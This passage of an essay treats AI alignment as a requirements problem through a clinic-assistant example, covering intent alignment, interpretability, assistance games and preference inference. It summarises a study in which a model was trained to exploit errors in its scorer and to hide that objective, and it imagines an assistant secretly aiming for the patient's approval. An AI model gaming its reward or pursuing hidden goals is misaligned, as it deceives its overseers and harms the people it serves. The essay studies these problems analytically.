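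Rules of conduct have an advantage, since a filter can enforce them on every message without information about the patient. But the clinic chose 180 because of what it believes about strokes, and if research showed that the danger started at 170, it would change the rule. Designers want conduct for its own sake if they would keep the rule requiring it even after learning that the rule made patients worse off. For example, a clinic might forbid the assistant to claim to be a human doctor even if patients did better when it lied. Designers would not keep most medical rules under those conditions, because the purpose of those rules is to protect patients.

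Other rules of conduct look like interface rules but refer to the world. Whether the assistant has deceived a patient depends on what is true and what she believes. Whether it has helped a poisoner depends on who asked, and a poisoner and a worried parent may type the same question about a fatal dose. Developers can replace a rule against helping poisoners with one about the wording of requests, but the new rule will either turn away some parents or help some poisoners.

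Writing a rule down also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *Prompt Governance?* cites studies in which explicit statements of values reduced unsafe outputs, and others in which models resolved conflicts between values in ways the writers hadn't intended. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) adds that experienced programmers may question contradictory requirements, while AI systems may build something plausible that fits a flawed specification. A programmer who knows why the clinic wants a rule can notice that the rule doesn't serve that purpose, and designers may lose this safeguard when they give the same rule to an AI system.

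### What the system is trying to do

Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote the ARC report about the diamond in the vault, gives a different account of what designers want. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he called this property *intent alignment*.

In Christiano's example, an assistant thinks that H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Christiano considers the assistant aligned because it was trying to do what H wanted. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading, in which the description the assistant acts on matters, rather than the thing that fits the description. An aligned system can therefore misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a harmful side effect, and knowing more would make it a better assistant without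 making it more aligned.

If designers intend this, their requirement concerns the inside of the machine, not the interface or the world around it. The reference model cannot express such a requirement, because R cannot include terms for the machine's hidden states.

Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019), in *Superintelligence Safety*, found a related gap in a later version of the theory. They wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet pointed out that controlling an AI system far more intelligent than people is a requirements problem. In the version they examined, engineers are given domain assumptions K, goals G, quality constraints Q and preferences A, and have to find plans P such that:

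K, P |~ G, Q, A

The symbol |~ means that the conclusion normally follows but new information could overturn it. The goals in G all belong to the system's stakeholders. Kaindl and Ferdigg expect a superintelligent system to form its own goals while it runs, so they call for a new theory that covers both sets of goals and requires them to agree, but they do not supply one. They think existing methods can probably handle limits on what a system can do, such as confining it, but that choosing its motives will be much harder.

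They also raise the problem of designation. Even if engineers state a request for paperclips in formal logic, somebody has to say what counts as a paperclip in the real world, so a system could still misread the request.

Christiano's definition changes the first premise of the argument but does little to help an interface-level check. Suppose two assistants send exactly the same messages throughout a trial, but one is trying to make the patient healthier and the other is trying to win her approval. They would act differently only if the patient wanted something that was bad for her, which didn't happen during the trial. Their different aims are hidden on the machine's side of the interface, and the log doesn't show them either.

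The clinic would also expect the assistant's good intentions to lead to healthier patients. That expectation relies on further assumptions about the assistant's knowledge, its skill and the accuracy of its readings. Even a flight-control program that wanted to save the passengers would have pushed the nose down if it had believed the false reading that MCAS received.

Christiano would accept this. He separates motives from knowledge because he thinks the problem of motives is more urgent and needs different techniques. That is a sensible way to divide research, but it narrows what counts as success. Researchers could solve the alignment problem as he defines it, and the clinic's patients could still be sick.

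Christiano also calls his definition "extremely imprecise", because it is unclear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system. He thinks it is a mistake to equate a system's motive with the score its developers trained it to maximize, since evolution optimized people for reproduction, but it would be wrong to say that people have an incentive to maximize it. "What H wants" seems to him even more problematic than "trying".

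### Looking inside the machine

If the important facts are inside the machine, developers may be able to look there. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work, could do this to some extent by 2025. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal features, labelled "Texas", that became active between the mention of Dallas and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

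Samuel Marks and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), came closer to reading a motive. They trained a model to exploit known errors in the program that scored it, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing this. Three discovered the hidden objective. The fourth had access to neither the model's internals nor its training data. The successful teams searched the training data as well as the network, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have found by inspecting the network alone.

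These methods can help distinguish two assistants that behave alike, but they can't distinguish the clinic's two worlds, because a machine with the same signals in both can also have the same internal state. Like the reporter ARC proposed for its vault, inspection can't reveal a fact that never reached the machine.

Even when researchers want to know only about the machine's motives, they have to say what its internal states stand for. This is a designation, like the rule linking HeartStopped to a real condition. Suppose they find a feature that rises and falls with the patient's blood pressure. It might stand for the pressure in her arteries or for the number the cuff sends. During training the two always agreed, so the data fit both labels. The researchers could tell the assistant that yesterday's reading came from the husband's arm and see whether the feature changes. If it doesn't, "the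 number from the cuff" is the better label. If it does, they have ruled out that label, but others may still fit.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a reason to think that no inspection could settle the matter completely. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), he imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a different chemical that looks and tastes like water. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have been in the same internal state when they said "water". Putnam argued that the first man was still referring to H₂O and the second to XYZ, and concluded that a speaker's internal state does not fully determine what his words mean.

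The same would apply to an exact copy of the assistant used on a simulated patient. The feature works the same way in both machines, but in one it stands for a woman's blood pressure and in the other at most for a variable in the simulation. If Putnam is right, even a complete description of the network would leave out what its states refer to.

John Searle, who held that meanings are in the head, replied in *Intentionality* (1983). In his view, a speaker's idea of water is roughly "whatever has the same structure as the stuff that causes these experiences". This content is entirely internal, but it picks out H₂O for one man and XYZ for the other because each man's idea concerns his own experiences. David Chalmers later described internal content as a kind of rule that takes a way the world might be and returns what a term would refer to there (*The Components of Content*, 2002).

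Whichever view is right, the clinic can't establish that the patient is healthy by inspecting the assistant. If Searle is right, a perfect reading of the assistant might reveal the content "the pressure of the person who causes these readings", but someone would still have to find out who is wearing the cuff. The dispute matters more for Christiano's definition. If content is internal, researchers might be able to tell from the network alone that the assistant is trying to help. If Putnam is right, whether the assistant is trying to help this patient also depends on what it is connected to, so intent alignment is partly a requirement on the world.

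### Learning what people want

Designers might avoid fixed assumptions by building a system that learns both how the world works and what people want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now usually call an *assistance game*. Both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows the number θ that determines it. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and revises these probabilities as it watches the human act.

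In their example, θ is the value of a paperclip and 1 − θ the value of a staple. The human moves first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. It chooses 90 paperclips if its average estimate of θ is above 5/9, 90 staples if the estimate is below 4/9, and 50 of each otherwise.

Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, since these are worth slightly more. The following table compares this choice with making one of each to show the robot that the preference is weak.

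| Human makes | Robot's average estimate of θ | Robot makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| two paperclips | 0.75 | 90 paperclips | 1.04 + 46.8 = 47.84 |
| one of each | 0.5 | 50 of each | 1 + 50 = 51 |

The human gains 3.2 in the second round by giving up 0.04 in the first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore warn designers to expect that people will not simply demonstrate the best way to do a task, because people can often communicate more by doing something else.

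The original game doesn't address the clinic's first problem, because both players observe the complete state of the world. No arteries are hidden, and only the human's preference is unknown. A more elaborate game could hide part of the world from the robot, but the robot would then need assumptions about how the hidden part affects what it observes.

The robot also needs a model of how the human's actions depend on θ. If someone with a θ of 0.2 makes two paperclips out of habit, the robot will conclude that she values paperclips and make 90 of them. They are worth 18 to her, while 90 staples would have been worth 72. The robot can't know that she has played the game badly unless its model allows for habits.

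Later research has made assistance games much more practical. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier studies used around ten possible goals or fewer, and extends the method to about 10⁴⁰⁰ goals in an environment like the building game Minecraft. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that guarantee, over many rounds, close to 63 per cent of the reward of the best fixed joint strategy. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held belief in computer science is false. But these games still need a model of the human. In the theory that *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) builds on, for instance, the robot assumes that people choose their actions to convey information.

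Several people can also want different things. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that people may then mislead the robot to get more of what they want. For example, a patient who thinks the clinic cares too much about her diet might exaggerate how much she enjoys salt. Fickinger and colleagues also explore how far people are discouraged from misleading the robot when doing so means acting against their own preferences.

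The model of human behaviour is more than a practical inconvenience. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour can't reveal what people want without some assumption about how they choose. They describe a person by two things, a reward function r and a *planner* p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour π, where:

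p(r) = π

Consider a patient who should take one tablet in the morning and one in the evening. She always takes the first and never takes the second. At least five explanations fit this behaviour perfectly:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What a helpful assistant would encourage |
|---|---|---|
| to take both tablets | sensibly in the morning, but she always forgets in the evening | both tablets |
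| to take neither tablet | against her wishes in the morning, and in the evening she skips the tablet whatever she wants | neither tablet |
| to do exactly what she does | perfectly | the morning tablet only |
| to do the opposite of what she does | as badly as possible | the evening tablet only |
| nothing | by a fixed routine | nothing in particular |

Watching her for longer would not help, because all five explanations predict the same behaviour every day. Every possible combination of tablets would be the right choice under at least one of them.

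Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and a program needs only a few extra instructions to construct each of the last three explanations from that behaviour, so these three are almost as simple as an explanation can be. The second explanation reverses both the reward and the planner of the first. The two reversals cancel out, so it predicts the same behaviour and is about as simple as the first. Simplicity therefore can't identify the first explanation as the right one.

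They go further and conjecture that, for real people, the reasonable explanation is more complicated than the three degenerate ones, arguing that it has to include how strongly each bias affects each decision. All their results about simplicity require a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the right answer is the shortest.

Despite their proofs, Armstrong and Mindermann write that there is "no reason for despair". People judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must share what the paper calls *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which wishes are likely and what counts as acting sensibly. With a few of these, a system might learn the rest from data.

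The patient could also tell the assistant that she keeps forgetting. Logically, her words are more behaviour, and they would fit a patient who always says the opposite of what she wants. But the assumption that people usually mean what they say about their tablets is modest, and the clinic has other evidence for it. A language model may also be able to imitate the many judgments about forgetfulness and good sense in the human writing it was trained on, but its developers would still have to assume that these judgments are right about this patient. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that such judgments differ between cultures, and that the order of questions affects how people assess their own values.

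The theorem therefore rules out learning preferences from behaviour alone, but not from behaviour combined with modest assumptions. Assistance games replace a fixed goal, which may be wrong from the start, with a model of how people act, which the system can partly correct by asking them. Boeing's safety assessment also relied on such a model, but lacked evidence for its assumptions. An assistance game needs the same kind of evidence.

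### Moving the boundary

As with the heart monitor, designers can add sensors to bring hidden facts into the interface. The clinic could do this in several steps:

| Addition | What the assistant can now distinguish | What may still look the same |
|---|---|---|
| a pill dispenser that records each opening | a remembered tablet from a forgotten one | a tablet she swallows and one she throws away |
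| a camera that shows who is wearing the cuff | her arm from her husband's | a healthy patient and one with normal blood pressure but failing kidneys |
| a monthly blood test | healthy kidneys from failing ones | a patient whom the assistant helped and one who would have recovered anyway |

This objection has practical force because each addition deals with a real failure. But the dispenser detects only that somebody has opened it, and the laboratory receives only a tube labelled with the patient's name. Each sensor therefore depends on an assumption about what causes its signal. The patient may also object to the camera, and a clinic that respects her wishes will deliberately leave some facts unobserved.

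The clinic cannot observe some facts, however many sensors it adds. It wants to prevent strokes over the next ten years, but it has to decide now whether to keep using the assistant, and no sensor can record the future. Sensors also cannot record how the patient would have fared without the assistant. A trial can estimate the average difference the assistant makes for a group, but not the difference it makes for one person. Sensors can record that the patient says the reminders make her anxious, but not the anxiety itself.

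The boundary can sometimes include everything the designers care about. A chess program's moves are all at the interface, and they determine whether it has won. Designers can also check outcomes in a simulation, because they have access to its complete state. Bennaceur and colleagues use such checks in a method for finding failures in learning systems. Their example is a car with a learned pedestrian detector and an ordinary program that brakes when the detector detects someone. Software generates simulated crossings that vary the weather and the pedestrians' size, clothing and direction of travel. The car failed to brake properly for some children, for some people who crossed from left to right, and in some bad weather.

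Bennaceur and colleagues treat each failure as a counterexample to "W and S imply R" and allow three repairs. Engineers can change the system, for instance by retraining it on pictures of children. They can also refine the requirement to express more precisely what people need, or revise the domain assumptions to state more clearly where the car may drive. Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim the search is complete, since it covers only the features somebody has included in the simulation.

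The third repair is the easiest to misuse. When the car failed in extreme fog, they concluded that the domain assumptions, W, had not set clear enough limits. Excluding such fog from W makes the implication true again without changing the car, but this protects pedestrians only if somebody keeps the car off the road in such fog.
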